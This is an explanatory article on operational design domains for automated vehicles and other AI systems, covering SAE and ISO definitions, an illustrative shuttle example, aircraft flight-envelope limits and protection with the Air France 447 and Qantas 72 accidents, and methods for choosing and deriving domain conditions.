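# Operational design domains: stating, checking and enforcing where an AI system may operate

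## What an operational design domain is and what it claims

An operational design domain (ODD, or "domain" for short) is the set of conditions that engineers have designed an automated system for and in which they claim it is safe. For a driverless vehicle, the conditions usually concern the roads, weather, light and speed. The term comes from automated driving, but people who test other machine learning systems now use it too. Nobody can show that a vehicle drives safely everywhere, because nobody can list every situation it might meet. But a team may be able to show that it drives safely on a few dozen known streets in light rain, and the domain records that restriction.

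Most writers take their definition of an operational design domain from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, wrote this edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). J3016 defines the domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include, but are not limited to, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. The first version, from 2014, used "driving mode" instead of "operational design domain". SAE dropped that phrase as imprecise because it left out many of the conditions that matter.

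Some of the document's examples are very narrow. One vehicle runs only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. A truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along prescribed roads.

An ODD belongs to a feature, and one car may have several features, such as a traffic-jam pilot for motorways and a parking function for garages, each with its own domain. Each feature has exactly one domain, however many variables (or attributes) define it. SAE International adds that the feature will operate as designed only when all of those variables meet their criteria, so a feature on the wrong type of road is outside its domain even in good weather.

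### Where the driving levels come in

J3016 sorts features into six levels, 0 to 5, by what the system does and what it leaves to a person. Up to level 2, a human driver supervises the whole time and decides when to switch the feature on or off. Features at levels 1 and 2 also have domains, but the driver has to keep within them. From level 3 upward, the hardware and software, called an automated driving system (ADS), perform the entire driving task while engaged. A level 3 system needs a person who stays ready to take over when the system signals. A level 4 system needs nobody in reserve because it can bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, by itself. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's driverless cars as the present-day example of level 4.

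At levels 3 and 4, then, the system takes over the driver's job of keeping to the domain. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503, sets out how to describe a domain and applies mainly to these two levels.

Level 5 has an unlimited domain, by which SAE International means any road and any conditions, within the vehicle's region of the world, in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. A level 5 car could still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road.

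### An example shuttle

Consider a driverless level 4 shuttle that carries passengers around a town. The shuttle is invented and its limits are illustrative; they come from no real operator. Its domain has seven conditions:

- it runs on mapped streets with posted limits up to 50 km/h;
- its own speed is at most 40 km/h;
- rain falls at no more than 5 mm/h;
- visibility is at least 150 m;
- standing water is no deeper than 5 cm;
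- there is daylight or street lighting;
- there is no active construction zone.

All seven conditions must hold at the same time. Roadworks put the shuttle outside its domain even in daylight, with dry roads and clear visibility. Only some of the conditions can be controlled. The shuttle's software can limit its speed to 40 km/h, and route planning can keep it on mapped streets, but no one can control whether rainfall exceeds 5 mm/h.

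### What the domain is often confused with

The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where an operator means to use a system, whether or not the designers had them in mind. BSI (2023), the British standards body, follows ISO 34503 in defining it as the real-world conditions that an ADS may experience during its deployment, some of which may lie outside its ODD. Suppose the town wants to run the shuttle on a riverside road that floods to 10 cm a few times each winter and fills with fog in November. Flood and fog belong to the target operational domain but not to the ODD, and the larger the gap between the two, the more often the shuttle will have to stay in its depot or stop on the way. Usage of the terms varies. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, introduces the ODD as the "target environment" for which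 developers built the system, which conflates the two ideas, but later describes it as the boundary within which the system must work properly.

Legal permission is a separate matter. If the town licenses the shuttle for weekdays only, then on a clear Sunday it is inside its domain but forbidden to run. A licence can also be wider than the domain, covering streets that nobody has mapped. SAE International separates law from capability in a similar way. A system that can drive every road in the United States, but is legally barred from crossing into Canada or Mexico, can still count as level 5 because the border reflects no technical limit. In practice, the domain can become part of the legal permission, since regulators ask for it and may write it into a permit. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, includes "ODD definition and restrictions" in its outline of state requirements, current as of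 December 2025. Permission can also change while the vehicle stays the same. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation on the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems, which will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

An operational design domain does not include conditions that a system merely happens to cope with. Even if an engineer has watched the shuttle get through rain of 8 mm/h, such rain is outside the domain, because no one designed for it or gathered the evidence to support a claim about it. A failure at 3 mm/h does not change the domain either. It means that the manufacturer has claimed something false and has to repair the system or redraw the limits. Not every limit reflects technical ability, because a manufacturer may also set the domain with revenue or risk management in mind, as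 SAE International notes.

D stands for the operational design domain, T for the target operational domain, L for the conditions in which the law permits operation, and C for the conditions in which the system is in fact safe. The manufacturer claims that D lies within C. The operator may run the system where D and L overlap. Conditions in T but outside D will eventually occur, and someone has to plan for them. The system is also safe in conditions in C but outside D, but no one has established this, so an operator who relies on it is guessing.

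### The form of the claim

The safety claim is a conditional. For the shuttle, with A₁ to A₇ standing for the seven conditions, S for the safety requirement and c for any situation the shuttle may be in, it reads:

A₁(c) and A₂(c) and … and A₇(c) → S(c)

The claim is that the system meets its safety requirement whenever all the domain's conditions hold. The domain specifies only the conditions, so someone has to state the safety requirement separately, and a weak requirement makes the claim weak. According to UN News (2026), new UN rules on automated driving require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, which is a demanding standard. Such a requirement concerns rates, so neither a single crash inside the domain nor a thousand uneventful trips is enough to show whether the system meets it.

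A conditional whose left-hand side is false is true whatever the right-hand side does. When the rain reaches 7 mm/h, the shuttle might slow down and park or it might drive into a wall, and the claim survives either way. It has no content there. Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the shuttle causes harm once per million hours inside its domain and once per ten thousand hours outside, and that it spends 2% of its running time outside. The overall rate per million hours is

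0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98

which is about three times the rate that the manufacturer advertises. Everything claimed about the domain is true, and two-thirds of the harm happens beyond it.

So a manufacturer who wants passengers to be safe takes on three further duties: to prevent use outside the domain, to detect an exit from it during operation, and to reach safety after an exit. SAE International includes all three in its description of levels 3 and 4. The system permits engagement only within its ODD and, while driving, determines whether it is about to leave the ODD. If it is, a level 3 system prompts the waiting person in good time to take over, while a level 4 system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if necessary. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, safety assurance guidance from the University of York, gives a similar list. The developer must show that the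 vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then achieves a safe state by handing control to a driver or reaching a minimal risk condition.

A manufacturer can describe a domain perfectly and still neglect all three of these duties. The duties follow from the gap in the conditional. J3016 is a set of definitions and imposes no requirements, and ISO leaves monitoring of the conditions outside the scope of its standard.

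Detecting an exit depends on what counts as one. On a strict reading, the shuttle leaves its domain as soon as any one condition stops holding. SAE International allows that a passing change need not count. In its example, a level 3 motorway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines meets a short stretch where they have faded, and it continues using a digital map or the vehicle ahead. When a longer gap follows, it asks the person to take over. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the system to decide during the drive what counts as an exit, and a claim whose conditions shift in this way is hard to check. Designers can avoid the problem by including the tolerance in the condition, for instance "lane lines visible, with gaps of at most three seconds", so that the strict reading works again.

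After leaving its domain, a system may have to reach safety in conditions that no safety claim covers. SAE International accepts that an ADS may operate temporarily outside its domain during fallback, its term for the response to an exit or a failure. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe how this can go wrong in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. An automated vehicle reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it in. Halfway through, the radio connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the ADS cannot carry out an adequate stopping manoeuvre because it is already outside the conditions for which it was built. The vehicle might hit a construction worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. They propose setting the boundary by the ability to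 stop safely, so that the vehicle goes only where it can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition. The example shows that fallback needs its own safety claim, with conditions that extend beyond the domain.

### Narrow and wide domains

The manufacturer chooses the conditions under which its safety claim applies, so it can always make the claim easier to defend by adding conditions or tightening them, which leaves fewer situations to analyse and test. Hawkins recommends this, saying that further restrictions may be necessary where a developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions. In the extreme case, a shuttle's domain is empty, so the shuttle never leaves the depot and nothing could refute the claim that it is safe within its domain.

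Tightening a domain makes the shuttle less useful and usually makes it leave the domain more often. Five of the shuttle's conditions (rain, visibility, standing water, light and construction) are largely beyond its operator's control. If each held 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 95% of the time, and the shuttle would be outside its domain for some 40 minutes of a fourteen-hour day. If tighter limits meant that each condition held only 97% of the time, that would rise to about two hours. The true totals would be somewhat lower because bad conditions overlap, as when heavy rain cuts visibility and fills the dips in the road, but tighter limits would still increase the time outside. Each exit in mid-trip relies on detection and fallback, which have to work when the main safety claim no longer applies. If the fallback is poor, a narrower domain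 can therefore make the service more dangerous even though it strengthens the claim.

A system can leave its operational design domain without conditions getting worse. SAE International gives the example of a level 3 feature for dense motorway traffic, which has to hand the car back to its driver when the jam clears. Most people would consider the clear road easier to drive, but it is outside the feature's domain.

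Some systems avoid the trade-off because their operators control the surroundings. SAE International points out that airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed courses have run at level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course behind physical barriers and are protected from the weather and other outside events, so the domain is very simple and the vehicle hardly ever leaves it. A level 3 feature that works on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is much harder to build despite its lower number. The example shuttle is also designed for level 4, but it runs on public streets, where its operator cannot put up barriers or shield it from rain.

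## How aircraft operating limits are set and enforced

Aircraft also travel through weather nobody controls, and aviation regulators set limits on safe operation decades before anyone defined an operational design domain for a driverless car. Engineers establish what the aircraft can withstand, then set an operating limit below that. They publish the limit in the flight manual and display it to the pilots. In some aircraft, the flight computers also enforce it.

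### The flight envelope

The flight envelope is the region within which an aircraft can fly without losing control or damaging its structure. US rules for large aircraft, which date from 1964, define the structural part of the envelope as an area on a graph. The current text, the eCFR's *Part 25—Airworthiness Standards*, plots airspeed on one axis and load factor on the other. Load factor is the aerodynamic force perpendicular to the aircraft's length, divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees, when everyone on board feels twice as heavy. The aircraft must be strong enough to withstand every combination of airspeed and load factor inside the area and on its edge.

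The top edge is the highest load factor for which engineers have to design:

n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds. Whatever the formula gives, n may not be less than 2.5 and need not be more than 3.8. The formula gives 2.5 at 50,000 lb, so 2.5 is the minimum for every heavier aircraft, including all large airliners. The bottom edge is at −1 up to the design cruising speed, then rises in a straight line to 0 at the design dive speed. The design dive speed forms the right-hand edge.

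The left-hand edge comes from aerodynamics. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of its speed. If the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep, the wing stalls, meaning the smooth airflow over it breaks away and lift drops. An aircraft that stalls at 140 knots in level flight can reach a load factor of at most (200/140)² ≈ 2.0 at 200 knots, and needs about 221 knots to reach 2.5. Below that speed, the wing stalls before the pilot can overload it.

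A load factor of 2.5 corresponds to the limit load, the greatest load that engineers expect in service. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. Engineers multiply the limit load by a safety factor of 1.5 to get the ultimate load, a load factor of 3.75 here, which the structure must bear for at least three seconds without failing. If a pilot pulls the aircraft to a load factor of 3, the structure may bend permanently but should not fail.

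### The speed margin

The design dive speed is the highest speed for which engineers show that the structure is sound. They do not have to find the speed at which it would break. Under Part 25, the design cruising speed may be at most 0.8 times the dive speed, so a dive speed of 400 knots allows a cruising speed of up to 320 knots.

Manufacturers may use a smaller margin if they justify it with a set manoeuvre. The aircraft starts at its cruising speed, flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees steeper, and then pulls up at a load factor of 1.5. The margin must cover the speed gained and must also be wide enough for gusts, instrument errors and differences between airframes. At high altitude, where the speed of sound sets the limit, the margin is normally at least Mach 0.07. Analysis can justify a smaller one, but never below Mach 0.05.

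Pilots work to a third figure, the maximum operating speed. EASA's *CS 25.1503 Airspeed limitations*, part of the European counterpart to the US rules, caps it at the design cruising speed and requires it to be far enough below the dive speed that accidentally exceeding the dive speed is "highly improbable". The flight manual must give the maximum operating speed and state that pilots may not deliberately exceed it in climb, cruise or descent, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 25.1583*. In the cockpit, symbols on the speed display mark the limits, and an overspeed sets off a warning. *Jet airspeed limits*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, explains that jets have a "maximum operating" speed instead of a "never exceed" speed because the effects of flying close to the speed of sound build up gradually, so exceeding the limit by a few hundredths of a Mach number does not cause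 a sudden loss of control.

Some of the limits in the European rules look much more like those of an operational design domain, including the kinds of operation allowed, the extremes of air temperature and altitude, and the wind and runway slope for take-off and landing. For variable factors such as these, EASA sets the extremes at the values for which the manufacturer has shown compliance. The rule for certain kinds of icing is even more like an operational design domain. If a manufacturer has not certified an aircraft for them, pilots may not fly into them on purpose, and a crew that meets them anyway must leave all icing conditions.

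### Enforcement by the flight computers

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's stick movements into electrical commands to the control surfaces, so they can also block dangerous inputs. Airbus introduced this kind of protection across all the critical limits with the A320 in 1988. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), it limits angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank and load factor, and raises engine thrust when the aircraft is running short of speed and height. Boeing's equivalent is softer, with Airways' *Airbus flight laws* describing visual and sound alerts and resistance in the controls that a pilot can push through in an emergency.

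The computers follow a set of rules called a control law. When failures deprive them of data or equipment, they switch to a law with less protection. For the A330, the aircraft in both accidents below, the French accident investigation bureau set out the laws in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

| Control law | Stick forward or back | Stick left or right | Protection against stalling |
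|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | commands a load factor | commands a rate of roll | computers cap the angle of attack |
| Alternate 1 | commands a load factor | commands a rate of roll | warning only |
| Alternate 2 | commands a load factor | moves the surfaces directly | warning only |
| Direct | moves the surfaces directly | moves the surfaces directly | warning only |

Under normal law, an A330 cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. The normal-law protections remain after any single failure, but some combinations of failures remove them. Airbus reports that loss-of-control accidents are 89% less frequent for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. Those aircraft differ from older ones in other ways too, so protection may not account for the whole reduction.

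Protection can also allow smaller margins. Part 25 lets manufacturers design for lower load factors if features of the aircraft make the usual ones impossible to exceed in flight. In 2025 the business-jet maker Gulfstream proposed a smaller gap between cruising and dive speed for its GVII-G400 because the aircraft has high-speed protection, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Such aircraft depend on their protection in a way that older designs do not, so regulators have had to consider what happens if it fails. One solution, in EASA's *CS 25.331 Symmetric manoeuvring conditions*, is to lower the maximum operating speed while the high-speed protection is not working. The manufacturer must show that such failures are remote, and the aircraft must alert the pilots to them.

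### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the aircraft's Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes whose pressure readings give the airspeed. In BEA's worked example, a blockage causes an A330 flying at 272 knots to show an airspeed of 97 knots.

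The A330 has three airspeed measurements, and its main flight control computers normally use the middle one. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the other two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate 2 law. They also switch if the airspeed in use drops by more than 30 knots in one second. This voting works well when one probe is faulty, but ice can affect several at once.

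At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong, and the autopilot and some other automatic systems disconnected. The flight computers reverted to alternate law. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system was "reacting as designed" when it rejected the data. Two copilots were flying by hand, at high altitude, without the cap on angle of attack. In cruise at Mach 0.8, an A330's usual angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning, and the cockpit did not display the angle. The copilots' inputs destabilised the flight path, and the aircraft stalled. The captain returned from a rest break about a minute and a half after the trouble began. Nobody on the flight deck diagnosed the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

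BEA's list of causes includes inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, so the missing protection did not cause the stall on its own. But normal law would have stopped those inputs from stalling the aircraft, and it was no longer active when the crew made them.

The stall warning remains available in alternate law, but it also depends on airspeed. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stops. The designers intended this to prevent false alarms, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to work. But in a deep stall the measured speed can fall below 60 knots, so the warning can stop when the aircraft is furthest outside its envelope. Lowering the nose, which is the correct response, may then raise the speed and set the warning off again.

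### Qantas 72

Eight months earlier, on 7 October 2008, another A330 had the opposite problem. ATSB, the Australian accident investigator, describes it in *In-flight upset* (2011). Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 ft between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air and motion data units began to produce brief false values, or spikes. Many arose because the unit attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. The unit sent false angles of attack to the flight computers as valid data.

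Two minutes later the computers pitched the nose down, although the aircraft's real angle of attack was normal. The captain pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

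The computers compared the three angle-of-attack values. When all three agreed, the computers used the average of values 1 and 2. When either value 1 or value 2 differed greatly from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get past the check. Airbus did not find the flaw through peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations or tests when it developed the system in 1991 and 1992.

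The ATSB found no other case of the failure in over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. It judged the failure rare enough to meet the certification requirement for its severity, but Airbus still redesigned the algorithm.

### Measuring the boundary

On the Air France flight, the computers rejected bad speed data and stopped enforcing the limit. On the Qantas flight, they accepted bad angle data and acted to enforce a limit that the aircraft had not reached. Stricter validity checks let less false data through but cause protection to be lost more often, so protection can be no better than the measurements it relies on. The same trade-off applies to a domain monitor, the part of a system that checks during operation whether the system is inside its domain.

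One way to ease it is to measure the same quantity by different means. According to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023), all its aircraft have been available since 2021 with a backup that works out airspeed from angle of attack, weight and load factor. The physics is simple. Lift equals load factor times weight, and it also depends on speed and angle of attack, which gives

V = √(2nW / (ρ₀ · S · C_L))

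Here n is the load factor, W the weight, ρ₀ the density of air at sea level, S the wing area and C_L the lift coefficient, which engineers know for each angle of attack. V is the airspeed in the form used for structural limits. The result depends on the angle of attack and not on the Pitot probes, so this backup would work much better in the Air France failure than in the Qantas one. Airbus has also added more protections to alternate law since 2020.

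### What carries over to a domain

The speed margin is a good model for designers of other systems because it is based on a scenario of how far a system could drift past its limit before someone recovers it. Suppose the example shuttle's engineers had sound evidence that it drives safely in rain of up to 8 mm/h. If a shower can intensify by 3 mm/h before the shuttle notices and parks, the limit of 5 mm/h is about right. A slower sensor would require a lower limit.

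By analogy with the European rule on failed protection, a shuttle whose rain sensor has broken should not keep the same domain. Its operator might restrict it to days with a dry forecast. Sensors also have their own operating conditions. BEA notes that heavy concentrations of ice crystals can exceed the conditions for which Pitot probes are qualified. In effect, Air France 447 left the domain of its probes before it left its flight envelope. Fog or dirt could likewise put the shuttle's cameras outside their operating conditions while the shuttle relies on them to measure visibility.

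Much of the rest of the aircraft method does not transfer to AI systems. The structural envelope has two main variables, airspeed and load factor, with weight and altitude altering its shape. Engineers understand how loads change between one point and the next, so they can test a limited number of points and calculate the rest. If a wing holds at a load factor of 2.5, it will hold at 2.3 at the same speed and weight. Test results for a vision system do not support the same inference. The system might detect pedestrians in rain of 5 mm/h and miss them in 2 mm/h when the sun is low and the road shines. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of variables. Two variables with ten steps each give 100 combinations, and six give a million.

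Enforcement is also harder on the road. Envelope protection works because the flight computers can lower the angle of attack by moving the elevators, but the shuttle's computers cannot keep rainfall within a limit.

Some of a domain's conditions, such as "no active construction zone", are not quantities, so a safety factor of 1.5 cannot be applied to them. The closest equivalent to a margin is a broad definition, under which the shuttle would treat any row of cones as roadworks and stop more often than necessary. Someone would still have to decide whether a parked van with two cones behind it counts, and a more accurate sensor would not settle that question.

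## Deciding which conditions belong in the domain

Certification rules specify the main variables of an aircraft's structural envelope, but the designers of an automated vehicle first have to work out which variables define its domain. They describe the service they intend to offer, survey the place where it will run and list the attributes that could matter there. Then they analyse the hazards, set limits based on what the system can be shown to do, and record what they have excluded. They may repeat these steps several times, because analysing a hazard can reveal an attribute that nobody had listed.

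### From the service to a list of attributes

The first description can be loose. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) starts with "tilling a wheat stubble field" and then adds the weather and the region. For the example shuttle, "take passengers around the town" would become named streets, running hours and seasons.

The next step is to survey the target operational domain. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) starts with the road network, identifying the roads, describing their fixed features, and then looking for constraints within them. In the shuttle's town, surveyors would record how often the riverside road floods and how deep the water gets, so that the town can decide whether to leave that road out of the route.

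To turn the survey into attributes, the team can start from a taxonomy, a standard list arranged in levels. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of ISO 34503, has three top-level classes. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, including a drawbridge, even though it opens and closes. Environmental conditions are the weather, light, data connections and the state of the air. Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including the automated vehicle itself.

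Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, had already set out these classes for BSI in a specification usually called PAS 1883. BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), turned the document into a guide to the ISO standard. Some entries from the 2020 edition show how the levels work:

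| Class | First level down | Second level down |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | drivable area | road type, surface, geometry, signs |
| Scenery | temporary structures | roadworks, refuse collection |
| Environmental conditions | weather | wind, rainfall, snowfall |
| Environmental conditions | illumination | day, night, cloud, artificial light |
| Dynamic elements | traffic | density, type of road user, ambulances |
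| Dynamic elements | the vehicle itself | its speed |

All seven of the shuttle's conditions fit in the taxonomy, but going through its categories shows that none of the seven covers ice. All seven can hold on a clear, freezing morning while the shuttle slides through a junction, so its designers need an eighth condition, such as a minimum road temperature.

The lower levels also show what a simple limit leaves unspecified. Khastgir's optional bands for rain are light (below 2.5 mm/h), moderate (up to 7.6), heavy (up to 50), violent (up to 100) and cloudburst. The shuttle's limit of 5 mm/h falls in the middle of "moderate", so its designers cannot state the limit by naming a band. They also have to state the period and area over which they measure the rain. A radar average over a square kilometre can stay below 5 mm/h while much heavier rain falls on the shuttle.

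### What the lists leave out

In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), Koopman and Fratrik argued that typical descriptions of a domain were too simple. Their example was guidance from NHTSA, which named road types, geography, speed and weather and grouped everything else under "other domain constraints". In their experience with autonomous vehicle projects, the list of other constraints could be long and hard to compile without practice.

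Their own list has eight groups of factors. Some are physical, such as the slope of the road, glare and electromagnetic interference. Others concern people, including local customs about who goes first and the gestures drivers use to settle it. The list also covers differences between countries, the quality of radio links, the age of the map, and how often rare things such as toll booths and police stops occur. A blog version of the list, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), uses the example of Canton Avenue, a partly cobbled street less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh. The street is so steep that cars slide down it in winter, and anyone who defines a domain by drawing a circle around the city centre could include it by accident.

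Engineers validating an automated vehicle that learns from data have to cover every relevant condition in its training data and tests. If nobody lists a condition, nobody collects data on it or builds a way to recognise it, so the vehicle can neither handle it nor detect that it has left its domain. Even a rare condition can come up often in a large fleet. One that arises once in 100,000 trips will turn up about every five days in a fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day.

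The list comes from experience, and Koopman and Fratrik give no accident figures or ranking to show which factors matter most. They also say the list is almost certainly incomplete.

Later taxonomies cover much of the physical part. PAS 1883 has entries for cobbles, gradients, potholes, mirages, data connections and places where tall buildings block positioning signals, but none for social customs or the age of the map. ISO lets developers add attributes as long as each can be measured objectively and fits properly in the hierarchy. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the revised guide adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. In farming, Felske and colleagues add a category for the work process, such as harvesting, which changes the field as it proceeds. For shipping, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface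 Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) also counts component failures as part of the domain.

Some of the remaining gap is deliberate. ISO leaves the behaviour of other road users to test scenarios, which describe events inside or outside a domain. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, from the University of York's assurance programme, proposes a similar division because describing an open environment completely could be intractable. Its three elements are the things a system may have to interact with, what the system can do by itself, and the scenarios. This is a reasonable way to deal with customs and gestures, provided that somebody writes the scenarios. Otherwise, these factors can be missing from both the domain definition and the scenarios.

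### Hazards and limits

In a hazard analysis, the team asks when each of the vehicle's actions would cause harm. Hard braking, for example, is right when a child runs into the road but dangerous when a bus is following closely on a wet surface or when passengers are standing. The gap to the vehicle behind and the presence of standing passengers therefore become candidate attributes, though neither concerns weather or road type. Brettin and colleagues mention work by Nakashima and colleagues that uses a method of this kind, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in defining domains for autonomous ships.

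Once the team has chosen its attributes, it needs numbers to decide which conditions to include. Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri (2024), in *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, start from what the vehicle must be able to do and work back to the conditions in which its sensors are good enough. Their example is an automated lane-keeping system, which UN rules permit at up to 130 km/h. From those rules they derive that the system must detect objects at least 150 m ahead at that speed. In a driving simulator, a camera reached 204.8 m in full sunlight but only 135.0 m at night, so they excluded night driving. Adding a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, raised the range at night to 193.4 m, enough to meet the requirement.

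The numbers illustrate the method but are not enough to justify a real domain. The night scene had no light source, and Eichenseer and colleagues did not test rain or fog. Their exclusion of camera-only cars at night is also broader than necessary. The required range depends on speed, so such a car might still qualify if it drove more slowly.

### When one limit depends on another

A limit is conditional when the permitted value of one attribute depends on another, as in "at most 130 km/h by day and 100 km/h at night". ISO's draft gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. (PAS 1883 has the same figures in miles per hour.) The shuttle's limits are all independent, which is a problem, as the following invented figures show.

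Suppose the shuttle detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 60 m on a dry day. Street lighting in place of daylight cuts that distance by 40%, and so does rain of 5 mm/h. The shuttle takes half a second to react, then brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one. With v for speed, t for reaction time and a for braking, its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, this gives:

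| Conditions | Detects at | Stops in | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 60.0 m | 17.9 m | 42.1 m |
| Dry, street lighting | 36.0 m | 17.9 m | 18.1 m |
| Rain, daylight | 36.0 m | 26.1 m | 9.9 m |
| Rain, street lighting | 21.6 m | 26.1 m | −4.5 m |

The conditions in all four rows are inside the domain as its designers wrote it. Engineers who tested rain by day and darkness on dry nights would have found nothing wrong, yet the shuttle cannot stop in time on a wet night. The visibility condition does not rule this out, because the air can be clear for 150 m while a camera fails to pick out a dark coat at 25 m.

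At 30 km/h the shuttle stops in 15.7 m on a wet road, so a conditional limit of 30 km/h in rain after dark solves the problem. If each limit had to be independent of the others, the designers would have to keep the shuttle to 30 km/h all the time, or not run it in rain, or not run it at night.

Real domains can have the same weakness. Khastgir reproduces the domain for the Capri project, which ran a trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its separate entries allow wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm/h and operation by day or night. Together, they permit operation after dark in what PAS 1883 classes as heavy rain and a near gale. Khastgir warns developers to consider combinations of weather, and notes that a checklist may fail to capture dependencies such as "motorways, but only when there is no rain".

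There are too many combinations to write a rule for each, so the team must use the hazard analysis to find the attributes that interact. For the shuttle, a sign of interaction is that rain affects both how far its sensors can detect objects and how quickly it can stop.

### Coarse attributes and unlisted conditions

Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters (2024), in *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving*, find ISO 34503 too detailed for comparing systems. They reduce it to country, road users, road type, environment and speed, plus a space for anything else. A single line can then describe a motorway system that works by day and night, in dry and wet weather without frost, below 60 km/h. This is useful to a regulator surveying the market but too coarse for a safety claim, because "wet" covers both drizzle and cloudbursts, and naming a road type includes every surface and marking that usually goes with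 it.

Under a similar ISO rule, if a developer defines the domain only at a high level of the taxonomy, all the predefined sub-attributes count as part of it, even if the developer never mentions them. A manufacturer that lists "rainfall" without a limit has claimed that its vehicle is safe in a cloudburst. Finer attributes avoid such accidental claims but require more measurements and tests.

The designers also have to decide how to treat conditions they do not specify. Felske and colleagues describe two modes for this in ASAM OpenODD, a format for writing domains. Restrictive mode excludes unspecified conditions from the domain, and permissive mode includes them. The shuttle's original seven conditions do not mention ice, so restrictive mode would exclude it and permissive mode would allow it.

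Restrictive mode is the safer default because a forgotten condition leads to a cancelled trip rather than a crash. But it works only over an agreed list of attributes. Without such a list, it would exclude parades, fallen branches and everything else nobody wrote down, and the shuttle would never be inside its domain. With the list, restrictive mode cannot exclude ice if there is no entry for it. OpenODD lets designers set the mode for each attribute, so they can be restrictive about road types, where the options are few, and permissive about, for example, the colour of parked cars.

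Koopman and Fratrik recommend that developers either exclude each combination of factors from the intended operation or ensure that the system handles it. Developers should therefore record the reason for each exclusion. If they excluded night operation because the camera failed a test, a better camera may allow them to include it, but if nobody ran the test, they do not yet know what a better camera would have to do.

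### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts can write down only the interactions they understand. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from records of operation instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured conditions, which for the shuttle might be speed, rainfall and light. Their algorithm has five steps:

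1. Separate the records that belong in the domain from those known to lie outside it. Merge records that the instruments cannot tell apart, and set some of the inside records aside.
2. Around each remaining inside record, place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide bells, and isolated ones get narrow bells.
3. Combine the bells into a single score for any condition x, where αᵢ(x) is the height of bell i at x: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).
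4. Wherever the score is too high at a record known to lie outside, shrink the bell that contributes most, and repeat until the score is low enough.
5. Use the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold that will wrongly exclude no more than a chosen share of similar records in future. Conditions that score at or above the threshold are inside the domain.

If three bells have heights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 at some point, the score there is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. With a threshold of 0.7, the point is inside the domain, although no single record is close enough to put it there.

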